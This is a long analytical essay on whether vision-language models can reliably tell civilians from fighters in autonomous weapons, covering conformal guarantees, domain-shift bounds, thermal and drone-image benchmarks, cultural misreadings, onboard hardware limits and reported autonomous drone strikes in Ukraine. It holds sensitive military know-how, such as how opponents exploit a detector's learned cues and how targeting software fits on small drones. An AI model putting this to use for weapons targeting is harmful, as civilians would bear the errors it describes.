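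A weapon could use the same method with the labels "civilian", "wounded" and "fighter", and attack only when it had ruled out the first two. However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. In a town of 10,000 people, a 95 per cent guarantee allows 500 failures. All 500 could be civilians labelled only "fighter", even if the town has just 100 real fighters. Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating on civilians separately. To guarantee an error rate of 0.05 per cent for civilians, they would need at least 1,999 civilians in the calibration set, because with fewer the method could never rule out the label "civilian".

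The guarantee also assumes that new cases are drawn at random from the same source as the calibration cases, so that a new case is no more likely to be hard than the earlier ones. New sensors or a new region can break this assumption, and an opponent can break it deliberately. Suppose the software confidently mislabels men carrying firewood, who appear in 2 per cent of the calibration scenes, and the weapon ignores them. Once fighters notice this, they can all carry firewood. An opponent who wants the weapon to kill civilians, perhaps to discredit the army using it, can look for scenes it wrongly attacks and arrange more of them.

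The army can collect new scenes and calibrate again, but someone has to find out who the people in those scenes were, and by then the opponent may have changed tactics. Civilians adapt too, and if they learn to run from drones, running no longer means what it did in the calibration set.

No one in KnowNo's experiments tried to deceive the robot. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, and that the person helping the robot answers correctly. The robot can notice that there are two bowls and ask which one to use, but because of these assumptions, the guarantee does not cover a metal bowl that its camera has identified as plastic.

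### The cost of holding fire

A self-driving car can often stop when its confidence is low, but a weapon that holds fire may leave its own side's soldiers, or the civilians it is protecting, under attack. The weapon could refer unclear cases to a person. If it did so for 30 per cent of the town's 10,000 people, an operator would have 3,000 cases to judge, and hurried supervisors tend to approve the software's suggestions. Referral also needs a working radio link, and armies want autonomous weapons partly because the enemy can jam that link.

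Commanders will be tempted to lower the threshold, because they usually find out quickly when a weapon does not fire on someone who then kills a soldier, but may never find out that a person it killed was a civilian. If they keep adjusting to the failures they see, they would lower the threshold over a long campaign even if nobody intended to accept more civilian deaths.

A small change in the threshold can have a large effect. In Ortiz's experiment, lowering it from 0.71 to 0.54 raised the number of answers from 191 to 292 and the number of errors from about 18 to 66, so nearly half of the extra answers were wrong. An army could lock the threshold so that a commander in the field cannot change it, but somebody higher up could still change it and would hear the same complaints.

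The pressure would be weakest for an anti-tank weapon, which can hold fire on every doubtful truck and still destroy tanks. It would be strongest for a weapon used against people who plant bombs, because a reliably cautious one would rarely fire at them.

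## From internet training data to combat sensors

Vision-language models learn mostly from pictures on the web. People usually take these pictures from a few metres away, in daylight, and post the ones that come out well. A weapon's camera may point steeply down from a moving drone, filming in infrared at night through smoke. Motion blurs the picture, compression removes fine detail, and shelling may have left the street unlike almost anything in the training data.

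People also look small from the air. *MM-UAVBench* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from real drone footage in which the box around a person filled 0.2 per cent of the frame on average. At the footage's average resolution, that is equivalent to a square about 58 pixels on a side, including the whole person and anything in their hands.

Vision-language models make many mistakes even on clear images. How much worse they do on images from a weapon's sensors depends partly on how those images differ from the ones used in training.

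### Changed images, changed proportions and changed meanings

Sometimes the objects stay the same and only the images change. For example, an army might train its software on daytime colour video, then fly the drone at night with a thermal camera that shows each soldier as a pale smudge.

Sometimes the proportions of civilians and fighters change. Software that worked well over trenches, where almost everyone was a fighter, may later patrol a town where one person in a hundred is a fighter. Neither group looks different than before, but most of the people the software flags may now be civilians, as in the earlier example of a drone watching a town.

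The meaning of a cue can also change. Suppose that nearly everyone in a camouflage jacket was a fighter when the army collected its footage. Then winter comes, and farmers start wearing warm surplus uniforms that a depot has sold off cheaply. The jacket looks the same on camera, but the person wearing it is now probably a civilian.

### A limit on the error in a new place

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) worked out how much a model's error can rise when the model moves from one domain to another. They define a domain as a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the correct answer for each input. One example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and then used for a new user. The filter should help the new user if that user and the group broadly agree on what counts as spam.

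For a weapon, their result is:

*error in combat* ≤ *error on training-type data* + ½*d* + *λ*

- The error on training-type data is how often the model misjudges new scenes of the kind it trained on. Ordinary testing measures this.
- The distance *d* measures how much the pictures differ between the two domains, whatever the right answers are. Take two models of the same type and compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain. Half of *d* is the largest difference that any such pair can produce. Engineers can estimate it from unlabelled pictures, by training another program to tell the two sets apart.
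- The last term, *λ*, is the lowest total error, adding both domains together, that any single model of this type could achieve. If *λ* is large, no model does well in both places, and training on the first place alone can't be expected to produce a good model for the second.

(If engineers estimate the distance from a sample, the full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error.)

The jackets show why *λ* matters. Suppose one person in twenty wears a camouflage jacket both in the training footage and in the new town, and the pictures are otherwise alike. The people wearing them are all fighters in the footage but all civilians in the town. A model that learned to label anyone in the jacket a fighter makes no errors on the footage, and the distance is zero because the pictures match. But any single model must be wrong about the jackets in one place or the other, so *λ* is 5 per cent. The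 model's error in the town is also 5 per cent, because it labels every civilian in a jacket a fighter.

No amount of unlabelled video from the town would reveal this. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating *λ* usually takes at least some labelled examples from the new domain, so here somebody has to find out who the people in the jackets are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general result that if two possible new domains are consistent with the same training data but need different answers, no method that learns only from that data can guarantee a low error in both.

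The bound is often a loose upper limit. A program can easily tell thermal pictures from colour ones, so the distance between them may be close to its maximum. The bound then allows almost any error rate, even though the model might still do quite well. The bound also treats a missed fighter and a wrongly flagged civilian as equal errors, which an army should not do. Researchers have to test models on worse pictures to find out how well they perform.

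### Blurred, darkened and resized pictures

Systematic testing of this kind largely goes back to ImageNet-C. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took a standard set of photographs for object recognition and damaged them in fifteen ways, including noise, motion blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. They compared several networks with AlexNet, which dates from 2012. The later ResNet-50 got 23.9 per cent of the undamaged photographs wrong, against AlexNet's 43.5 per cent. It also made fewer errors on the damaged photographs, but mainly because it was better at recognising objects in general, and the damage caused about as many extra errors as it had for AlexNet.

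Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite experiments in which people coped with noise and blur better than networks did, even networks trained on the same kind of distortion. In another experiment they cite, training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

Vision-language models do better. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because the web contains many bad photographs. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven downloadable models on pictures altered in 133 ways. Their main comparison covered nine of the models, which scored between 85 and 91 per cent on clean pictures from MMBench. Severe darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average.

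Some much milder changes did more harm. A slight blur, as if through frosted glass, lowered scores by 8.1 points. Resizing the picture so that software had to fill in new pixels lowered scores by up to 34 points at its most severe. This is worrying because a drone does something similar when it zooms in digitally on a distant figure. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and a camera pointing straight down may show people in any orientation.

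No people took this test, and it did not use combat pictures, so it can't give an error rate for a weapon. It does suggest that an officer cannot judge by eye whether a picture is good enough for the software, which may cope with a picture that looks uselessly dark but fail on one that looks only slightly soft. Accuracy can also understate the harm done by image damage. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a model may still choose the right answer on a damaged picture but assign it a lower probability, which matters if a weapon holds fire below a certain confidence.

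### Thermal pictures

A thermal camera records heat, so faces, printed signs and the colours of clothing mostly disappear. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on thermal pictures. Nearly all recent models could tell a thermal picture from an ordinary one, but they were worse at interpreting it. On one set of road scenes, Qwen2.5-VL, a small downloadable model, miscounted the people by 3.55 on average, compared with 1.73 for human annotators. The errors were largest in crowded scenes, where warm outlines overlap.

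In another task, models had to identify which of two people had the warmer forehead, nose or chest. Gemini 3 Pro was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. When estimating a person's temperature, some weaker models occasionally answered 37 degrees, the usual temperature of a healthy body, without using the picture, and would presumably give the same answer for a corpse.

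Much of the difficulty with thermal images seems to come from a lack of training on them. In *RGB-Th-Bench*, Moshtaghi (2025) found that even the strongest of 19 models struggled with pairs of colour and thermal images, and attributed this partly to a shortage of well-captioned thermal images. After some extra training, Qwen2.5-VL's average miscount in the road scenes fell to 1.85, almost the human level. It improved less at comparing two people's temperatures, from 44 to 58 per cent. *Thermo-VL* (2026) reports that thermal training raised another model's score on Moshtaghi's image pairs from 61 to 69 per cent without making it worse on colour images alone.

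### The view from a drone

People scored 80 per cent on the test by Dai and colleagues, and the best of sixteen models scored 55. The gap was wider on questions about what someone in the footage intended, where people scored 89 per cent and the best model 58. Models sometimes confused attackers with defenders. But on both kinds of counting question, the best models scored slightly higher than people, who were right less than half the time.

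*Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including several from 2026, on pictures in which nine-tenths of the marked details filled less than 1 per cent of the image. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 66 per cent overall. People, who could zoom in, scored between 92 and 99.7 per cent depending on the task, so the pictures usually contained enough information to answer.

The models were worst at judging directions and positions, such as which way a pedestrian is facing or whether a car is turning. The best of them scored 36 per cent on these questions, against 96 for people and 25 for guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually answered that a vehicle was going straight, even when it was turning. A weapon with this fault might be unable to distinguish a woman running towards a checkpoint from one running away from it.

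Wu and colleagues also covered up small details that the right answer depended on, much as smoke might. On questions that required reasoning from a colour picture and a thermal picture together, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost five points lower with four such details hidden than with no pictures at all. Hiding unimportant areas of the same size lowered its score much less. The model had apparently been misled by what it could still see. At the roadside, a picture that shows the child's spade but hides the seedlings could be worse than no picture.

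### The Marines and the cardboard box

Unlike fog, an enemy can deliberately change how it appears. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon analyst, describes an example in *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to detect people, and its engineers spent six days training it with a group of Marines. As Business Insider retells the story, the Marines then devised a game to test the robot. Eight of them put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected.

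HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* reports that Marines easily defeated a DARPA system that its developers had trained to detect people walking. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree.

That probably explains the result. In six days of footage, nearly every person had the outline and gait of somebody walking. A network that learned the outline and gait would have made few mistakes in training, so training didn't push it to learn anything more general. The Marines then approached without the usual outline and gait. A human guard has probably never seen a box cross a traffic circle either, but knows that boxes don't move by themselves and would go and look.

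The system was much simpler than today's vision-language models, which might well describe a walking box as odd, so the episode is weak evidence about what current models would miss. But training still reinforces any cue that works on the training data, and nobody has a complete list of the cues a large model relies on.

In this case the error would have endangered the soldiers behind the detector. Civilians are in more danger when fighters dress as civilians, because civilian clothing is then weaker evidence that the wearer is a civilian. Protocol I forbids feigning civilian status to kill or capture an enemy, but fighters do it anyway. If an army responds by setting its software to give civilian clothing less weight, the software will wrongly flag more civilians. The Ben-David bound is of little help here because it compares two fixed domains and, like the conformal guarantee, does not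 allow for an enemy who adapts.

### Training on the war itself

Engineers have an obvious reply to most of this, which is to train the models on the kind of pictures they will receive. Wu and colleagues tried it by training Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, on about 175,000 examples from drones. Its overall score rose from 53 to 70 per cent, higher than that of any general model they tested. It improved much more on some tasks than on others:

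| Task | Before training | After training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the same target in another frame | 40 per cent | 73 per cent | 51 per cent | 99.7 per cent |
| Recognising an object | 84 per cent | 96 per cent | 94 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Judging directions and positions | 36 per cent | 51 per cent | 36 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Explaining what caused something | 64 per cent | 72 per cent | 76 per cent | 97 per cent |
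| Inferring an activity or situation | 68 per cent | 71 per cent | 79 per cent | 97 per cent |

Training on drone pictures greatly improved how well models found and recognised things, but barely improved how well they worked out what was going on, and the much more general Gemini stayed ahead at that. The battlefield understanding objection is mainly about this second ability.

Extra sensors can help too, since a thermal camera can pick out a warm body in the dark. After the drone training, Wu and colleagues' model scored 7 points higher on paired colour and thermal pictures than it did with the more useful picture alone. Before the training, the second picture had added only 3 points. A model has to learn to combine sources, and many have not. When Dai and colleagues gave ten models a view from the air and another from the ground, seven scored lower with both than with the better single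 view. (That comparison is a little unfair, because in the field nobody would know in advance which view was better.)

Simulation can supply scenes that are rare or too dangerous to film, such as a wounded man trying to surrender during a firefight. But a programmer has to decide how the simulated man behaves and which details matter, so any mistake the programmer makes about what surrender looks like would become part of the training data. Simulated pictures also differ from real ones, which is another domain shift.

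Real footage avoids some of these problems, and Ukraine has more of it than any army had before this war. *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that in June 2026 more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war went into a dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes the Dataroom, a secure system where Ukrainian companies can train and check their software on military data.

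Ukraine's defence ministry also runs a platform called Avengers AI Labs. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access in August 2026. The platform's pictures come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors and show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. According to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026), up to twelve British companies may train models on the data, which stays inside the platform. Russia's defence ministry has announced its own platform for combat data, with more than 40 organisations taking part, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik.

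This footage should fix much of the problem caused by changes in the images, because it includes the smoke, infrared, steep angles and ruined streets that web photographs lack, and there is enough of it for software to learn what a tank looks like in all of these conditions. The ministry says that systems trained on Avengers data help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. That figure does not show how often they flag something that is not a target.

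Changes in proportions are harder to fix with this footage. Most civilians have fled the areas near the front line, and Antoniuk's list of object types does not include them. The footage may contain some civilians, but an army would need a great many reliably labelled examples to show that its software rarely mistakes them for fighters. Commanders can demand stronger evidence before the weapon flags anyone in a mostly civilian town, but only if someone has told them who lives there.

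Footage can correct for a changed cue only after the cue has changed and somebody has labelled the new examples correctly. Ben-David and colleagues proved that the more weight training gives to labelled examples from the new domain, the less the other two terms, distance and *λ*, matter. So an army that learned about the farmers' jackets could collect new examples and retrain its software, but until it did, the software would go on labelling the farmers as fighters.

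Labelling the data correctly may be the hardest part. It is easy to check whether a burnt-out vehicle was a tank, but if a drone operator kills a man in a camouflage jacket, the recording may go into the dataset as a successful strike on a fighter. If he was not a fighter, the next model will learn the wrong label as a correct one unless someone goes to the village and asks who he was.

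## Cultural differences in the cues that matter

Even with a perfect picture of a man firing a rifle into the air, an outsider may need local people to explain what he is doing. He might be shooting at an aircraft or celebrating a wedding. In July 2002, guests at a wedding in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, fired into the air, as guests there often do. American aircraft attacked and killed dozens of people. The US military said that anti-aircraft guns had fired on its planes.

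Meetings can be just as ambiguous. In March 2011 an American drone strike on a large meeting at Datta Khel, in north-west Pakistan, killed about forty people. Residents said the meeting was a jirga, an assembly of elders, settling a dispute over a mine. US officials maintained that the dead were militants. Men sitting in a circle while the older ones speak would fit either account. Funerals pose a similar problem. Muslims usually bury their dead within a day, so a strike can bring out a crowd of men with spades within hours, and a weapon could mistake these mourners for the dead man's comrades and attack them.

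Signs of surrender probably vary less between cultures. Most soldiers know what raised hands and a white flag mean, so the signs Wood relies on are the easier part of the problem. Local knowledge matters most with people who aren't signalling to the soldiers, such as wedding guests and mourners, because they have no reason to make their behaviour clear to a stranger.

### Why models know some places better than others

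A vision-language model learns what such scenes mean from captioned pictures and text, and a large share of both comes from rich countries. More than 80 per cent of the photographs in MS COCO, a widely used collection, come from North America or Europe, according to *See It from My Perspective* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024).

Filtering can add to the imbalance. Web captions are often wrong or useless, so developers commonly use a program to score how well each caption matches its picture and discard the poor matches. If that program was trained mainly on English captions, it may give a low score to an accurately captioned picture of an Ethiopian coffee ceremony.

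People also seldom photograph and explain their own customs. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of local norms in 16 countries. The team searched a large web collection for real photographs of people following or breaking these norms, but such photographs make up only 7.2 per cent of the picture pairs in the finished test. Image generators produced or altered the rest.

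The choice of labellers matters too. Ananthram and colleagues used a collection of thousands of paintings for which English and Chinese speakers had named the emotion each painting aroused. For some paintings, most English speakers chose a positive emotion and most Chinese speakers chose a negative one. Neither group was wrong, but a model trained on one group's labels will learn that group's reactions. The same could happen with labels such as "threatening".

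Ananthram and colleagues also tested six public models on recognising household objects, answering questions about pictures and naming the emotions in the paintings. The models did better on the Western examples than on the East Asian ones in more than 90 per cent of the results. Asking in Chinese reduced this gap in only half of the comparisons.

To look for a cause, the researchers built two sets of models with the same image encoder and training pictures. One set used Llama 2, a language model trained mostly on English text, and the other Baichuan 2, trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. With questions in Chinese, the Llama version was 1.5 times as accurate on pictures from English-speaking countries as on pictures from China, while the Baichuan version was only 1.17 times as accurate. The two language models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that training on more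 Chinese text helps a model interpret Chinese pictures. A ratio can also fall because accuracy on the Western pictures drops, so it doesn't give the error rate an army would need. DARPA partly funded the study through a programme on cross-cultural understanding.

### Accuracy by country

For *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding*, Awal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) had people from 11 countries write 2,378 questions about pictures of their own food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions. GPT-4o answered 76 per cent of the Brazilian questions correctly and 72 per cent of the Canadian, but only 43 per cent of the Nigerian. One question asked what an item in a picture is a sign of in Nigeria. The right answer was royalty, but GPT-4o answered "coral beads", which identifies the object but not the wearer's authority.

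Part of the difference between countries comes from the questions. Nigerians' answers agreed only 62 per cent of the time, so no model could have scored close to 100. Even so, GPT-4o scored more than 13 points below local people in Nigeria, Iran, India, Turkey and Ethiopia, and less than 7 points below them in Canada and the United States.

Broader tests found similar gaps. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) covered 30 countries and 31 languages. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and notes that models did worse on CVQA in the local language than in English, even on questions about local culture. It also reports that models in *CultureVLM* (2025), which covers 188 countries or regions, did worse on African and Asian concepts than on Western ones.

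Scores for non-Western countries on the test by Awal and colleagues rose steeply in the first half of 2024, so the gaps may be smaller for today's best models. Smaller models may still do best on questions about the region they come from. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a text test of everyday knowledge, European models with fewer than 20 billion parameters did best on average on questions about Europe, Asian models on Asia and North American models on North America.

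Al Nazi and colleagues' own test is closer to what a soldier has to do. It has 5,095 questions about what people in culturally varied pictures think, feel or intend. The best model, a small one, scored 93.9 per cent, but no model scored above 83 per cent on questions about false beliefs. The high scores may be misleading. The researchers suspect that models tended to choose answers that described people kindly, and that these were often correct. This tendency would make a weapon more cautious, but it would not help it distinguish a wedding from an ambush.

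### What a gesture means

People in the United States cross their fingers to wish someone luck, but in parts of Vietnam the same gesture can be deeply offensive, especially to women. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) covers 288 pairings of a gesture with a country, drawn from 25 gestures and 85 countries. About five people from the country's region judged how offensive each gesture was there.

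The researchers then showed models a gesture that is harmless in the United States but offensive in another country, and asked whether someone could use it there with its American meaning. One question was whether someone could cross their fingers to wish a person luck in Vietnam. GPT-4o got 82.8 per cent of these questions wrong.

But when asked directly how offensive a gesture was, GPT-4o erred in the other direction. It flagged 87 per cent of the offensive gestures but also 58 per cent of the harmless ones. The purpose suggested in the question seems to have influenced the answer at least as much as any knowledge of the country did. That would be a serious fault in software that an army prompts to look for hostile behaviour. Describing the scene led vision-language models to flag even more of the harmless gestures.

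*NormViz* tests newer models on 3,272 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair differ in one detail that matters in the local culture. For example, a guest in Japan might give a plate decorated with three fish, which has no special meaning, or four, which is offensive because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". The model has to label each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and gets credit for a pair only if both labels are right. Random guessing would get about 11 per cent of pairs right. Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 got 22.7 per cent.

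Many of these errors would not matter for a weapon, since nearly two-thirds of the pairs contrast a meaningful act with a neutral one. The more worrying result is that GPT-5.2 still got more than half of the pairs wrong when the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions. Its score rose to 45.3 per cent, so misperception explained some of its failures. Leading models do well on most everyday situations when the scene is described in words, but here they often failed to identify what the described act meant to the people there.

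The results do not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. Kenya and India were the hardest, with 17 of the 21 models scoring below their own overall level. Fifteen models did so for the United States, the same number as for China, though the American result rests on only 92 pairs. Egypt was among the easier countries.

A model may recognise a gesture and still choose the wrong response to it. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight settings, such as a building site with a moving crane. At the building site, a raised palm may be an order to stop, but elsewhere it may be a greeting. GPT-4o, by then an old model, named the gesture correctly 98.4 per cent of the time but chose the right safety response only 53.3 per cent of the time. A program that ignored the pictures and always gave the most common response for each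 setting would have scored 58.3 per cent.

### Regions in the military tests

The military tests vary the region but describe everything in words, so they do not require a model to interpret a local cue. Drinkall simulated crises in three regions, partly to look for regional bias in the choice of targets. Ninety simulations split evenly among three models and three regions give ten per combination. If a model attacked civilian objects in three of ten runs in one region and six of ten in another, the difference could easily be chance.

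WARBENCH covers more regions, but unevenly. Li and colleagues set 49 of its 136 scenarios in Asia and 29 in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 13 in post-Soviet Eurasia and 10 in the Americas and the Caribbean. The scenarios also omit country names, so a model could only guess where each one took place.

A better test of regional bias would set the same events in different regions and compare which targets a model selects and which scenarios it refuses. If a model refused less often when a war was set in one region, its refusals would give civilians there less protection.

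### Comparing models with foreign soldiers

Foreign soldiers misread these cues too. People decided to attack the wedding and the jirga, and people mistook the hospital's arches for a sign of the Taliban. A weapon that misread weddings less often than foreign soldiers do would be an improvement.

There is little data for a direct comparison. Awal and colleagues asked for questions that outsiders would find hard, and the human scores in their test come from people who know the culture. A young American soldier on a first tour would probably score well below GPT-4o's 43 per cent on the Nigerian questions.

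But soldiers do not have to rely only on what they know when they arrive. An army can send an interpreter with a platoon, and a soldier who hears shots can ask whether somebody is getting married. Over a tour, the soldier may learn which day the market is held and who the elders are. An army could have a local adviser check a drone's mission before launch, but the adviser would not be there when the drone came across something unexpected. The model would probably do better than a newly arrived soldier working alone but worse than one with an interpreter, so a fair comparison would have to include both.

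### Who would supply the local data

Developers can train a model on local examples. In *NormViz*, training on about 64,000 generated pictures with explanations raised a small model's score from 14.9 to 27.7 per cent, slightly above Gemini 3 Flash's. The largest gains were in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. But its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points, so a higher average can hide a loss for one population.

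An army would most need such data about people living under an enemy's control, who are also the hardest to recruit as labellers. They may refuse or answer falsely because they expect the army to use their answers to kill their neighbours. Emigrants are easier to reach, but they may have left twenty years ago or belong to one side of a civil war. The army's own soldiers could label the footage, but then the model would learn their misunderstandings.

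Developers can use public text in the local language without anyone's cooperation, and the experiment with Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 suggests that it would help. This works best for languages with a lot of writing online. But the text may describe customs that the war has changed. For example, families who used to fire into the air at weddings may stop after hearing that a wedding was attacked.

Local data can also lead a model to treat everyone in a country as alike. Awal and colleagues attribute the low agreement among Nigerians and Rwandans partly to differences between groups within each country. On one set of questions in *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a Gemini model scored 60 per cent in Amharic and 38 per cent in Oromo, both of which are spoken in Ethiopia. Some of that gap may come from differences in the model's proficiency in the two languages, but a single score for Ethiopia would have hidden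 the gap altogether.

A weapon could make the same mistake with people. If its model has learned that men in a province carry rifles at weddings, it may correctly spare the guests at most weddings. But it may also treat an attacker's rifle in the crowd as harmless, or flag a family from a minority with different customs as suspicious because their gathering does not look like a wedding.

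## Which models can run inside a weapon

Frontier models, which run in data centres, have most of the best scores so far. A drone can use such a model over a radio link, but if the enemy jams the link, the drone can run only an onboard model, one small enough for the computer it carries. A frontier model's score is therefore weak evidence of how a jammed drone would perform.

The largest frontier models have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, and some have more than a trillion, according to Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones*. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 GB, while the Jetson Orin Nano Super, a $249 computer that NVIDIA sells for robotics, has 8 GB of memory.

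### Memory, power and time

The model has to share those 8 GB with the video and the rest of the drone's software. If the model doesn't fit, the computer must keep fetching the missing weights from storage, and *LazyWeights* (2026) notes that storage speed then determines how fast the model runs.

The Orin Nano Super uses up to 25 watts, which on a small drone comes from the battery that also powers the motors. If the motors use 200 watts, another 25 shortens the flight by about a ninth. Nearly all of the power the chip uses turns into heat, and the chip has to slow down if it gets too hot.

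Time is the tightest limit for a model that reasons in writing. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026) explains that a model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so the speed of reading usually depends on computing power. But it has to write one token at a time, because each depends on the ones before, and for every token the chip must fetch the weights from memory again. Much of the chip sits idle while it waits for them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting limit for a single stream of text:

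*tokens per second* ≤ *memory bandwidth* / *bytes of weights read per token*

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can fetch from memory in a second. For the Orin Nano Super, it is 102 GB. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB, so it can write at most about 25 tokens a second. A 500-token chain of reasoning, which is less than a page, then takes at least about 20 seconds. In that time, a drone moving at 25 metres per second flies about 500 metres, and the child by the road may have stood up and left.

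Real speeds are lower. NVIDIA measured 19 tokens a second for a model of this size, at which the reasoning would take 26 seconds, or 650 metres of travel. The software tested in *LazyWeights* used only 40 to 64 per cent of the board's bandwidth. At that rate, the reasoning would take 31 to 50 seconds.

A drone could circle while the model finishes, but the enemy may shoot it down and the scene may change. Alternatively, the model could answer without reasoning first. *EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) timed an 8-billion-weight model on a larger board, the Jetson AGX Orin. By its figures, the model needs about 0.4 seconds to read a 512-token prompt and 0.1 seconds to write each token, so a one-word verdict would take about half a second.

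Ordinary image recognition is much faster still, because it doesn't generate text. NVIDIA ran one small vision network on the Orin Nano Super at 314 images a second. A cheap onboard computer can therefore check for familiar objects thousands of times in the time a language model takes to reason once about what they mean.

### What armed drones have carried so far

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators told The New York Times for its investigation of the strike. The drone had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules in the drones' wreckage. The module from the fatal drone was unencrypted, so they could read which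 types of target its software had been trained to recognise. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software was to pick the final target, such as a propane tank.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed two men in their forties and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

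Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. That supports the account of the hardware but not the account of what the software did. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

The deaths seem to have resulted from a steering failure, so they are not evidence that the software mistook a person for a propane tank. But the drone might have been just as dangerous if it had steered correctly. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) describes the software as object recognition. A program that looks for propane tanks can find one without detecting the people sheltering beside it, much as the Harpy can find a radar without detecting the school underneath. *AI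 Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Software that understood the scene would have helped only if the operators had wanted the drone to hold fire near civilians, but they had sent it to a petrol station in a city.

Ukraine may have used autonomous drones against people two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a test of ten drones near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their radio links, searched for targets and attacked without human approval, but Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that operators later inspected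 the area with piloted drones and found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy described the drones' behaviour as "Everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, only the choice of area protected civilians. Wood similarly argues that a commander can respect distinction by using a limited weapon in the right place, and this might work on a stretch of front line that all civilians have left. But it would not protect a soldier who tries to surrender. Kokhanovskyy also said that nobody could watch the drones' video, so there may be no way to learn whether any soldier tried to surrender.

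None of these reports describes software that reasoned about a scene. Meduza adds that armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock onto a target an operator has already chosen. So, on the public evidence, language models' progress on tests of common sense has not reached the weapons that have killed people. The critics' description from around 2012, of machines that match patterns without understanding what is going on, still fits these weapons well.

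That could change without new hardware, since a Jetson Orin can run a small vision-language model, but it is unclear how much a small model understands.

### Making the model smaller

Engineers fit more ability into a small computer mainly through quantisation and distillation. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks an 8-billion-weight model from 16 GB to 4 GB and raises its maximum writing speed fourfold, but it also rounds off differences between weights that may matter. Distillation trains a small model on a large model's answers, and often on its written reasoning, so the small model learns from worked solutions it probably would not have produced itself.

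Kubwimana and Huang tested reasoning and ordinary models on the AGX Orin with 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions. An 8-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote 811 tokens per question on average and took 87 seconds. An ordinary model of the same size took 6.6 seconds, and the distilled model was only 5.7 per cent more accurate. When the researchers cut the distilled model off after 128 tokens, so that it would answer within ten seconds, its accuracy fell 34 per cent below the ordinary model's. A weapon with a few seconds to decide would therefore do better with a model that answers directly than with a reasoning model cut off before it finishes.

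Quantisation to 4 bits reduced the distilled models' accuracy by 0.6 to 6.2 per cent and made them two to five times faster. That trade-off is good for exam questions but may be worse in war, because Li and colleagues found that small models, which already did badly on their law-of-war scenarios, complied with the law even less after quantisation.

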